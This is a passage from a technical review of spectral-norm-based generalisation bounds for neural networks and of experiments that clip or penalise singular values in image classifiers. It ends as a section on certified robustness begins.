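Large networks can also fit images with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* points out that a bound that depends only on which labellings an architecture can produce therefore gives the same value for real and random labels. A useful bound has to depend on the weights that training found.

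### A bound from margins and norms

The bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in that 2017 paper uses the spectral norms and the margins. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training images, every network of the given architecture and every $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \widehat{R}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

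$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{K}\rho_i\|A_i\|_2\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\|A_i^\top - M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\widehat{R}_\gamma$ is the share of training images with a margin of at most $\gamma$, including those that the network gets wrong.
- $N$ is the number of training images, and $B$ is their root-mean-square Euclidean length.
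- $A_1, \ldots, A_K$ are the full matrices of the $K$ layers, and $\rho_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation after layer $i$, which is 1 for a ReLU.
- $M_i$ is a reference matrix that someone chooses before seeing the data, such as zero, the initial weights or, for a residual network, the identity.
- $\|A_i^\top - M_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of $A_i - M_i$.
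- $\tilde{O}$ hides constant and logarithmic factors.

Take the two-pixel matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). After subtracting the reference, the row lengths add up to 4.47 if the reference is zero and 2.83 if it is the identity. Dividing by the matrix's spectral norm, 3, gives ratios of 1.49 and 0.94, so a layer closer to its reference contributes less.

The bound divides the norms by the margin because, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes, rescaling the weights could otherwise shrink the bound without changing any prediction.

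If each of twenty layers has spectral norm 2.5, the product of the norms is about 91 million. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$, which is about 224 for 50,000 images, gives about 400,000. If each norm is 1.1 instead, the product is about 6.7 and the result is about 0.03. This difference is the numerical argument for keeping norms near one.

However, the correction factor can make the bound vacuous even when the product is 1. Suppose a network has ten layers, each an orthogonal matrix with 1,000 rows, and the references are zero. Each row has length 1, so each ratio is 1,000 and the correction factor is about 31,600. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 and no biases has a margin of at most $1.41B$ on an image of length $B$. The main term is therefore at least 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

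Scaman and Virmaux calculated the product to be 36 million for AlexNet, which was trained on about 1.2 million images. With zero references, every ratio is at least 1, so the correction factor for the network's eight layers is at least 23. I estimate roughly that the margin $\gamma$ would have to be more than 700,000 times the typical length of an image for the main term to fall below 1.

Bartlett and colleagues divided each training image's margin by $RB/\sqrt{N}$ and compared the resulting distributions instead of reporting a single value of the bound. They used an AlexNet trained without batch normalisation or weight decay. The raw margins looked similar for CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels, but the normalised margins were clearly larger with real labels. They were larger still on MNIST, which is an easier task. On CIFAR-100, which sorts similar photographs into 100 classes, they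 were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The normalised margins thus ranked the tasks roughly by difficulty, although the bound was too loose to predict the error on any one task.

### Where the product comes from

Infinitely many networks have bounded norms, so the proof replaces them with a finite list, called a cover. Every network in the original set has outputs on the training images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of those of some network on the list. The logarithm of the list's length takes the place of $\ln H$.

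For a single layer with $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs, Bartlett and colleagues approximate the weight matrix by an average of $t$ matrices from a fixed set of $2dm$ simple ones, so there are at most $(2dm)^t$ such averages. The error is at most $ab/\sqrt{t}$, where $a$ bounds the sum of the weight matrix's row lengths and $b$ bounds the total size of the data entering the layer. An error of $\varepsilon_i$ therefore takes $t = a^2b^2/\varepsilon_i^2$ simple matrices, and the logarithm of the number of possible averages is about $t\ln(2dm)$.

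The other layers affect both $b$ and $\varepsilon_i$. Earlier layers can enlarge the data by the product of their norms, which increases $b$. Later layers can magnify an approximation error by the product of theirs, so $\varepsilon_i$ has to be smaller by that factor. The list for layer $i$ therefore depends on

$$a_i \prod_{j\neq i}\|A_j\|_2 = \frac{a_i}{\|A_i\|_2}\prod_{j}\|A_j\|_2,$$

which is the product of norms times the ratio in the correction factor. The powers 2/3 and 3/2 come from splitting the total error $\varepsilon$ among the layers so that the combined list is as short as possible. The margin enters because an output error matters only if it is large compared with $\gamma$.

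The proof assumes that the error at each layer points in the direction that the layer stretches most. It therefore uses the product rule again, and the resulting bound ignores cancellation between layers.

Bartlett and colleagues partly answer whether a better proof could remove the product of norms. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random signs, and prove that it grows at least in proportion to $r$ for the set of all ReLU networks whose norms multiply to at most $r$. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, object that such lower bounds reflect the size of the outputs more than the complexity of the set. The lower bounds also don't cover norms near one or losses with an upper limit, such as the margin loss in the theorem.

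### The same product from noisy weights

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) derives the same product from how much random noise the weights tolerate. If a network works equally well when its weights are slightly wrong, those weights need less precision, and fewer distinguishable networks fit the data.

They first add a noise matrix $U_i$ to each layer. As long as $\|U_i\|_2 \le \|A_i\|_2/K$, the output for an image of length at most $B$ changes by no more than

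$$eB\left(\prod_i\|A_i\|_2\right)\sum_i\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|A_i\|_2}.$$

They then choose the noise level $\sigma$ so that, with probability at least one half, this change stays below $\gamma/4$. A larger product of norms requires a smaller $\sigma$.

The last step is the PAC-Bayes theorem, which bounds the gap by how far the distribution of the noisy trained weights is from a distribution chosen before training. Here both are Gaussian with the same $\sigma$, and the second is centred on zero. Their divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by $2\sigma^2$, so less noise means a larger bound. If no layer has more than $h$ units, the gap is at most

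$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{BK\sqrt{h}}{\gamma\sqrt{N}}\prod_i\|A_i\|_2\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\|A_i\|_F^2}{\|A_i\|_2^2}}\right).$$

Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of Bartlett's bound is always at least as good as theirs. Their version makes the effect of the other singular values easier to see, because $\|A_i\|_F^2/\|A_i\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For the two-pixel matrix, with singular values 3 and 1, this ratio is 1.11. Dividing the matrix by a constant doesn't change the ratio, while clipping the singular values at 1 raises it to 2, the maximum for a matrix of this size.

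Orthogonal layers always have the maximum ratio, which is $h$ for a square matrix with $h$ rows. Neyshabur and colleagues calculate that their bound improves on counting parameters only if the ratio is much smaller than $h/K$, even when the product of norms is as small as the margin allows. Making a layer orthogonal therefore controls the product but makes the other factor in the bound as large as possible.

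### Counting shared weights once

Both bounds were developed for fully connected layers, but they also apply to a convolution written as its full matrix, which repeats each filter's weights at every position. If a layer applies 64 filters at 32 by 32 positions, the sum of row lengths counts each filter 1,024 times. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples this count, even though the layer has the same number of weights.

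Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, removed this dependence on image size. In their basic setting, images have length at most 1, and every convolution starts training with spectral norm 1. Let $M_i$ be the initial matrices, $W$ the number of trainable weights, with shared weights counted once, and $\beta = \sum_i\|A_i - M_i\|_2$ the distance that training has moved the layers. If the training has kept $\beta$ within a limit of at least 5, then with that limit in place of $\beta$ the gap is at most

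$$C\sqrt{\frac{W(\beta + \ln(1/\gamma)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

for some constant $C$ and any $\gamma \le 1$. The product of norms is still in the proof, but only inside a logarithm. A layer that has moved by $\beta_i$ has norm at most $1+\beta_i$, so the product is at most $e^\beta$. A cover of a set with $W$ adjustable weights has a length proportional to the $W$th power of this product, and its logarithm is therefore about $W\beta$.

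Long and Sedghi compare the two approaches on layers that start as the identity and then have $1/k^2$ added to every weight of their $k$-by-$k$ kernels. With ten layers, three channels, 3-by-3 kernels and 32-by-32 images, the network has 810 weights. For 50,000 training images, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Bartlett's bound is about 88 million and Long and Sedghi's is 0.7. But for a network with 17 million weights, their main term would be about 41 even at $\beta = 5$. Their bound does not grow exponentially with depth, but it is of little use when there are many more weights than images.

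Long and Sedghi also trained ten-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. The generalisation gap rose with $W\beta$, as the bound suggests. It stayed almost flat as the networks became wider, which they attribute to a fall in $\beta$.

As *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out, this theorem limits the layers' initial norms and their distance from their initial weights, rather than their norms after training. Capping the trained norms also limits that distance, because two matrices of norm at most 1 are at most 2 apart. For 20 layers that start at norm 1, a cap of 2.5 on the trained norms guarantees that $\beta$ is at most 70, while a cap of 1 guarantees that it is at most 40. The tighter cap lowers the worst-case value of the main term by about a quarter.

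Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, also count each filter once but keep the norms outside the logarithm. Their bound nearly vanishes when the trained weights are close to the initial ones, while Long and Sedghi's never falls below the order of $\sqrt{W/N}$. However, Ledent and colleagues' bound still contains a product of spectral norms. They explain that anyone proving such a bound has to choose which quantities go inside the logarithm, so one bound can't have both advantages. For each layer, they reduce the product by replacing the norms of the earlier layers with the largest size of any image patch that reaches that layer, measured on the training data.

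### Low rank and sparsity

Newer bounds combine the counting of parameters with the use of norms. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use all the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$ of each layer through the sum

$$\sum_k \left(\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1}\right)^p .$$

For $p = 2$ this is the ratio in the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. As $p$ approaches zero, every nonzero singular value counts as 1 and the sum becomes the rank of the matrix. If all layers use the same $p$, the product of norms is raised to the power $p/(p+2)$ in the final bound. A product of 91 million therefore contributes a factor of about 9,500 for $p = 2$, 450 for $p = 1$ and 2.4 for $p = 0.1$. The theorem holds for all values of $p$ at once, so users can choose the value that gives the smallest bound.

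A small $p$ helps only if most singular values are zero or nearly so. For fully connected layers of width $h$ and rank $r$, the number of training examples needed then grows like $hrK^2$. Ordinary training seems to favour low rank. In a network of $K$ linear layers without activations, penalising the squared weights is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of the whole network's matrix, each raised to the power $2/K$, which is 0.1 for 20 layers. Orthogonal layers have full rank, so this part of the bound is no smaller for them.

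Nong and Ledent apply the same idea to individual weights. They split each weight matrix into a few large entries, which they count, and many small ones, which they treat through their norm. The product again has exponent $p/(p+2)$ when all layers share the same $p$, here between 0 and 1. In the limit of small $p$, the gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{N}\times \text{number of nonzero weights}}.$$

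Their version for convolutions counts shared weights once. In their experiments, these bounds grew more slowly than earlier ones as networks became larger. But these results give more reason to try setting small weights to zero than to try lowering the largest singular value.

### From a smaller bound to a smaller error

Lowering the norms of 20 layers from 2.5 to 1, with everything else unchanged, would divide the product in Bartlett's bound by 91 million, the low-rank bound with $p = 0.1$ by 2.4, and the worst case of Long and Sedghi's bound by 1.3. All three are valid upper bounds on the same kind of gap, so we can't tell from a fall in one of them how far the gap itself will fall. If a bound drops from 400,000 to 4,000, the test error may go up, go down or stay the same.

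Lowering the spectral norms usually lowers the margins too. As the margins shrink, more training images drop below any given $\gamma$ and $\widehat{R}_\gamma$ rises. Neyshabur and colleagues' proof covers the extreme case, where the product of norms is less than $\gamma/(2B)$. No score can then exceed $\gamma/2$ in magnitude, so every margin is at most $\gamma$ and $\widehat{R}_\gamma$ equals 1. The bound is therefore uninformative when the norms are too small, as it is when they are too large.

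Weight decay shrinks weights without clearly improving the quantities in the bound. When Bartlett and colleagues added it at several strengths, the normalised margins on CIFAR-10 did not visibly increase. They left open how to design a penalty that does increase these margins.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the bounds at least rise and fall with the error as the number of training images changes. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, updating the weights after every image, and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

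Test error fell as $N^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $N$. The bounds of Bartlett et al. and Neyshabur et al. grew at least as fast as $N^{0.68}$, despite the $\sqrt{N}$ in their denominators. Ten times as many images would reduce the error to about 37% of its former value but make the bounds nearly five times as large. Larger values of $\gamma$ did not remove this growth.

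Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the requirement that training and test error be close for every network in a set at once. They prove that it can fail even for a linear classifier. In their example, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its class and a very large number of random ones. Training sets the classifier's weights to the sum of the training inputs, with a minus sign for one class. The informative coordinates contribute 4 to the margin of every input. The random ones contribute about 32 for a training input, because that input is part of the sum, and almost nothing for a new one. The classifier is therefore right on nearly all new inputs.

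Reversing the signs of the random coordinates in the training set gives a dataset as probable as the original, but the classifier's margins on it are about 4 − 32 = −28, so it gets every input wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for most datasets, each paired with any classifier that training on one of them could produce, and it cannot exclude all pairs like this one. Even a bound restricted to the classifiers that training finds is therefore close to 1, although their test error is close to 0.

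They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on. The spheres had radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as the training set grew, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, the network misclassified every moved point.

Defenders of norm-based bounds can reply that the experiment used an unfavourable setting. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behave better when each update uses a larger batch of images. Their theorem also covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far the test error can fall below the training error as well as how far it can rise above it, though they know of no easy way to make the existing techniques one-sided. Ledent and colleagues list other approaches that do give bounds below 1 for practical networks: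 compression, data-dependent priors and direct optimisation of the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter say that such results usually hold for a compressed, randomised or otherwise modified network instead of the original one.

Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes an explicit penalty such as weight decay, and controlling singular values is also explicit regularisation. If every layer has norm at most 1, the product of the norms can't grow with the training set. But a cap would not help in the linear example. The learned weights already point in the direction with the highest average training margin for their length, so maximising that margin under a cap only shrinks them. The predictions stay the same, and uniform convergence still fails. A cap can help only where it changes more than the scale of the weights, for example by making the classifier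 rely less on the random coordinates.

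## Does controlling singular values lower test error?

In an intervention, researchers train the same network with and without control of its singular values and compare the test errors. Most interventions found a modest improvement on small images. In a correlation study, researchers train many networks in different ways and check whether those with smaller norms have smaller generalisation gaps. The largest such study found the opposite, that networks with larger norms tended to have smaller gaps.

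### Clipping a residual network

Sedghi and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network with batch normalisation and 2.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They chose the learning-rate schedule by grid search and clipped the singular values of every convolution once every 100 steps.

| Clipping threshold | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2% |
| 1.0 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% |

Thresholds of 2.5 and 3.0 made little difference, because the layers' norms were only between 2.5 and 2.8 before clipping. The threshold of 0.1 did surprisingly little harm, probably because batch normalisation restores the scale that clipping removes. The spectrum stays flatter, with all the singular values that used to exceed 0.1 now about equal.

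On the 10,000 test images, the best threshold reduced the number of mistakes from about 620 to 530. Each error rate has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points from the random choice of test images, so that choice is unlikely to explain the 0.9-point difference. Results also vary between training runs, and Sedghi and colleagues report one error rate per threshold without saying how many runs it is based on. They also compared the thresholds on the test images, which makes the best one look slightly better than it is. A threshold of 1.0 gave a similar gain, so the improvement is less likely to be the result of a lucky run.

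They then removed batch normalisation and trained the network for 100 epochs with each of 150 combinations of settings: five initial learning rates, two batch sizes, three schedules for lowering the learning rate, and five clipping choices (none, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0). The best result came with clipping, and clipping also made the error less sensitive to the other settings. Clipping also did better in a similar search with batch normalisation. However, only 30 of the 150 combinations had no clipping, and the best of 120 runs will usually beat the best of 30 even if clipping has no effect. The lower sensitivity to the other settings is harder to explain this way.

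Sedghi and colleagues also clipped the reshaped kernel instead of the convolution. With a threshold of 0.2, the best accuracy was the same as with exact clipping. This doesn't show whether the convolution's own norm matters to the gain, because the two methods may have produced similar norms. A convolution's norm can be up to three times that of its reshaped 3-by-3 kernel, so clipping the reshaped kernel at 0.2 leaves a convolution with a norm between 0.2 and 0.6. That range includes 0.5, the best threshold for exact clipping.

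The gain doesn't require calculating the norm exactly. It also doesn't seem to require strict enforcement, because with both methods, clipping after every step gave slightly lower accuracy than clipping every 100 steps. Both methods also shrink the weights and flatten the spectrum, and either effect could explain the gain.

### Penalties and large batches

Yoshida and Miyato tested their penalty, which applies to the reshaped kernel, with batches of 64 and 4,096 images per weight update. Large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors, but networks trained with them usually do worse on new images. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. NIN is a convolutional network with small fully connected networks inside its layers. In DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The STL-10 dataset has only 5,000 labelled training images.

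| Network and data | Batch size | No penalty | Weight decay | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
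| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

The spectral penalty gave lower test error than training without a penalty in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 5.8 percentage points. Few people train without any weight decay, so weight decay is the more relevant baseline. The spectral penalty's average advantage over weight decay was 2.0 points with large batches but only 0.2 with small ones, where weight decay did better in two of the four comparisons. Yoshida and Miyato don't mention repeated runs.

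The spectral penalty's advantage over weight decay with large batches may partly come from how Yoshida and Miyato set the weight decay. They used the same coefficient, 0.0001, at both batch sizes. Each update shrinks the weights in proportion to the coefficient times the learning rate. The larger batch size had a learning rate ten times higher but 64 times fewer updates per epoch, so weight decay shrank the weights only about a sixth as much in each epoch. The spectral penalty weakened in the same way, but its coefficient was 0.01, which may have left it strong enough. Yoshida and Miyato noticed that the generalisation gap grew with batch size under weight decay but hardly grew under their penalty, and they left the reason open.

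They defined the gap as the smallest difference between training and test accuracy once test accuracy had passed a fixed level. They write that their penalty clearly gave the smallest gap in every setting except STL-10. By their own figures, DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with small batches is another exception, with a gap of 8.0 points under weight decay and 9.5 under the spectral penalty.

Yoshida and Miyato also looked for evidence that lower sensitivity causes the improvement. During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the test images grew along with the generalisation gap, while the gradient with respect to the training images often shrank. They conclude that insensitivity around test images is crucial for generalisation.

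But the loss itself could produce this pattern. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is nearly zero when the network confidently classifies an image correctly, and has length about 1.41 when it confidently assigns the image to a wrong class. As a network becomes more confident, its gradients shrink toward zero on the training images, which it classifies correctly, and grow on the test images it misclassifies. The average gradient on test images can therefore rise with the gap even if the scores are no more sensitive than before.

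### Caps across datasets and architectures

Gouk and colleagues tested their cap, which rescales a layer whenever its norm exceeds a limit, on five image datasets. SVHN contains over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing. The table gives the test accuracy (%) when the cap limits the spectral norm. All the wide residual networks use batch normalisation.

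| Data | Network | Without cap | With cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 88.39 | 88.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, batch normalisation | 90.45 | 93.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 95.33 | 95.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 56.14 | 57.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19, batch normalisation | 64.17 | 70.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual network | 78.30 | 78.98 |
| SVHN | VGG-style | 96.95 | 96.59 |
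| SVHN | VGG-style, batch normalisation | 96.90 | 98.03 |
| SVHN | Wide residual network | 97.92 | 97.88 |
| MNIST | Two convolutions | 99.25 | 99.34 |
| MNIST | Two convolutions, batch normalisation | 99.27 | 99.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two convolutions | 91.49 | 91.64 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two convolutions, batch normalisation | 91.30 | 92.36 |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 13 comparisons. The gains were largest in VGG-19 with batch normalisation and much smaller in the wide residual networks, which were more accurate to begin with. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a layer's outputs to zero during training, helped the wide residual networks about as much as the cap did. On CIFAR-10, each method alone reached 95.64% accuracy, and combining them gave 95.92%.

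For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, Gouk and colleagues chose a limit of 4 per layer. With a limit of 2, the network underfitted. Over 19 layers, a limit of 4 bounds the network's Lipschitz constant only at $4^{19}$, or about 275 billion. The limit may have made the network less sensitive in practice, but the bound can't explain the gain.

Gouk and colleagues also tested Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, but got worse results than Yoshida and Miyato did. The penalty lowered the accuracy of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 from 88.39% to 87.30%, and the wide residual network on SVHN failed to train with it. Gouk and colleagues expected the penalty to do worse than their cap because the penalty uses the reshaped kernel. But Sedghi and colleagues clipped the singular values of the reshaped kernel without losing accuracy, so the strength or tuning of the penalty may have mattered more.

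Gouk and colleagues report single accuracies for the image datasets, but they ran repeated experiments on ten datasets of numerical tables. These used fully connected networks and two rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which trains and tests on different parts of the data. The spectral cap alone produced no statistically significant change on any of the ten. A cap based on the maximum norm, combined with batch normalisation, had the highest average accuracy on seven, but its lead over batch normalisation alone in the overall ranking was not significant. These networks have no convolutions, so the results don't settle whether controlling singular values lowers test error on images. In *MaxGain*, a paper on rescaling layers according to how much they enlarge training data, Gouk and others introduced an image dataset designed to make significance tests easier.

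In the 2020 journal version of their paper, Gouk and colleagues report that the gains are particularly noticeable when there is little training data. One would expect this if the cap reduces overfitting, since a network can more easily fit a small dataset by chance.

An experiment with artificial data illustrates how a cap on singular values could lower test error. Gouk and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 points of the function $\sin(x) + \tfrac15\cos(19x)$, a slow wave with a small, fast ripple. With a very low cap, the networks could not follow even the slow wave. With a somewhat higher cap, they followed the wave but ignored the ripple, and with a high cap they fitted both. Ignoring the ripple increased the test error here because the ripple was part of the true function, but it would reduce the error if the ripple were noise in the labels. Whether a cap helps therefore depends on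 how much of the fast variation in the training data is noise.

### Penalising the norm or flattening the spectrum

Grishina and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 90 epochs with a penalty on the sum of their tensor bounds. Without weight decay, the penalty raised accuracy from 73.10% to 73.96%. With weight decay, it raised accuracy from 73.84% to 74.99%. The looser bound from the four reshapings gave almost the same results, 73.96% and 74.91%, so estimating the norm more tightly improved accuracy little or not at all.

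They also tried penalties that make the singular values more equal. One is the ratio of the tensor bound to the kernel's Frobenius norm, a ratio that tends to fall as the singular values become more equal. Two others penalise a layer's distance from an orthogonal convolution. One measures this distance in the Frobenius norm, as earlier work had done, and the other uses a bound on the spectral norm. The table gives the best result for each penalty, all with weight decay.

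| Penalty | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.84% |
| Largest singular value (tensor bound) | 74.99% |
| Ratio of tensor bound to Frobenius norm | 74.98% |
| Distance from orthogonality, Frobenius norm | 75.32% |
| Distance from orthogonality, spectral norm bound | 75.99% |

Pushing all the singular values towards one thus gave larger gains than penalising only the largest. The generalisation bounds don't imply this result. In the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, for example, orthogonal layers give the worst possible value of the factor that depends on the singular values other than the largest.

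### Do networks with smaller norms generalise better?

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser, and trained each network until its training loss reached a set level. They then computed over 40 measures that theory or earlier experiments had linked to generalisation, and checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps.

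To compare the two orders, they used Kendall's coefficient $\tau$. For every pair of networks, one asks whether the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ disagree, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 if ranking networks by the measure gives the same order as ranking them by generalisation gap, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 on average if the measure is unrelated to the gap. Jiang and colleagues report a "very strong negative correlation" with generalisation for the measure based on the product of spectral norms, which is similar to the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. Networks with larger values tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the bound suggests. Measures of sharpness, which describe how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall.

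A single coefficient can mislead. Jiang and colleagues describe a measure that ranks networks correctly by depth but orders networks of equal depth at random. It reaches $\tau = 0.362$ although it captures only the effect of depth. They therefore also computed $\tau$ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting and averaged the results, which lowers the coefficient in this example to 0.11.

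Averages can still hide failures, so *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) looked at the worst case for 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues. For example, a measure that is always right in nine kinds of comparison and always wrong in a tenth has an average error of only 10%, but is useless for the tenth. Each of the 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental environment. None was robust across both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although some were fairly reliable in 90% of the environments on SVHN alone.

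More recent work also casts doubt on such measures. *Position* (2025), which includes results for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) also takes a pessimistic view, which a simple argument supports. If a measure depends only on the trained network and its training images, its value is the same whether the network's predictions for all other images are right or wrong. It therefore can't be accurate for every possible labelling of those images, and can work only under further assumptions about the data or the training method.

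### How control can help when the norm predicts badly

A negative correlation between norms and gaps doesn't mean that lowering the norms increases the gap. The following figures are invented.

| Dropout | Cap on norms | Product of norms | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 | 10 points |
| No | Yes | 50 | 9 points |
| Yes | No | 400 | 6 points |
| Yes | Yes | 200 | 5 points |

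The network with the larger product has the larger gap in two of the six pairs and the smaller gap in four, so $\tau$ is −0.33. Yet the cap reduces the gap by one point with or without dropout. The correlation is negative because dropout raises the norms and also reduces the gap, by more than the cap does.

Something similar may have happened in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. They found negative correlations for many norm-based measures specifically when training involved randomness. A network that trains under noise may need more steps to reach the required loss, and its weights can grow during those steps. The noise also keeps it from fitting individual images too closely. Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings, but none of them was a cap on the norms, so their results provide little evidence about what a cap would do.

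Batch normalisation also makes the product of norms an unreliable predictor of test error. It cancels the scale of the convolutions, so two networks with identical test errors can have very different norms. Clipping can still affect the error by changing the ratios between singular values, which the product of the largest ones doesn't measure.

Sharpness measures were the best kind of predictor of generalisation in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, but Yoshida and Miyato found that regularised DenseNets tended to have sharper minima than unregularised ones, despite generalising better. They suggest the minima are sharper because a small change to the weights has a greater effect when the weights themselves are small.

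Jiang and colleagues warn that interventions can also be misleading. Adding a measure to the loss as a penalty may make training harder, so the penalty can fail for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Ordinary training may also already keep the measure low, in which case a penalty would not help even if the measure affects generalisation. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence against a measure. If an intervention succeeds, it shows that the method works in that setting, but not that lowering the norm is the reason.

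### Learning rate, weight decay and chance

One alternative explanation is that norm control raises the effective learning rate in layers followed by batch normalisation. Gouk and colleagues saw their largest gains with batch normalisation, and they started all the VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 at the same nominal rate of 0.0001. If that rate was too low, the cap may have helped by raising the effective rate.

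The learning curves of their wide residual networks on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. For the first 120 epochs, the networks without a cap were much more accurate on test images, and the capped ones caught up only after the learning rate had dropped. Networks trained at a high learning rate often show the same late improvement. Gouk and colleagues cite earlier work showing that weight decay acts only through the learning rate in networks like these, but they report no test of whether their cap does the same. The cap also limits the multipliers of batch normalisation, which restricts what the network can compute, so the learning rate may be only part of the explanation.

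Sedghi and colleagues' learning-rate searches are evidence against this explanation. With batch normalisation, they tried rates from 0.01 to 0.3, so if the baseline only needed a higher rate, the search would probably have found one. Grishina and colleagues' ratio penalty provides stronger evidence. Multiplying a kernel by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so training can't reduce this penalty by shrinking the weights. The penalty still raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.1 points, about as much as penalising the norm. If repeated runs confirm this result, much of the benefit comes from a flatter spectrum rather than from small norms.

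The spectral penalty and weight decay seem to have different effects, even though the penalty was hardly better than weight decay in Yoshida and Miyato's small-batch experiments. In Grishina and colleagues' results, weight decay alone added 0.74 points, the spectral penalty alone 0.86, and both together 1.89, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains.

Differences of this size could still be partly due to chance. At an accuracy of 74%, the choice of 10,000 test images alone gives a standard error of 0.44 points, although comparing networks on the same images removes some of this error. All 14 runs of Grishina and colleagues that combined weight decay with some control of singular values beat the baseline of 73.84%, but if that single baseline figure was half a point too low by chance, every gain would look half a point too large.

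### Larger images

Almost all of these experiments used images of about 32 by 32 pixels. Only Grishina and colleagues worked at ImageNet scale, training a ResNet-34 with two kinds of spectral penalty at three strengths each.

| Penalty strength | Tensor bound | Four reshapings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.37% | 73.37% |
| 0.0001 | 73.51% | 73.39% |
| 0.0005 | 73.37% | 73.32% |
| 0.002 | 73.09% | 73.03% |

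The best result is 0.14 points above the baseline, or about 71 more of the 50,000 validation images classified correctly. Of the six penalised networks, three were slightly more accurate than the baseline and three were less accurate. The share of images whose correct class was among the network's five highest scores fell even in the best case, from 91.44% to 91.42%. A penalty strength of 0.002 reduced accuracy here, while a similar strength of 0.0022 gave the best result on CIFAR-100.

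The amount of training data may explain the difference. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet about 1.2 million, so a penalty has less overfitting to remove on ImageNet. The cap of Gouk and colleagues also made almost no difference to the wide residual network on SVHN, the largest of their datasets. However, the cap improved VGG-style networks with batch normalisation on SVHN, so a large dataset doesn't rule out a gain when the baseline is weak.

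## How does a bound on spectral norms become a guarantee against attack?

Experiments are needed to tell whether smaller spectral norms lower test error, but resistance to small perturbations can be proved. Given an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, we can run the network once on an image and calculate the image's certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation changes the prediction. In most networks this radius is far too small to be useful, and enlarging it requires both a special kind of network and special training.

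### Margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

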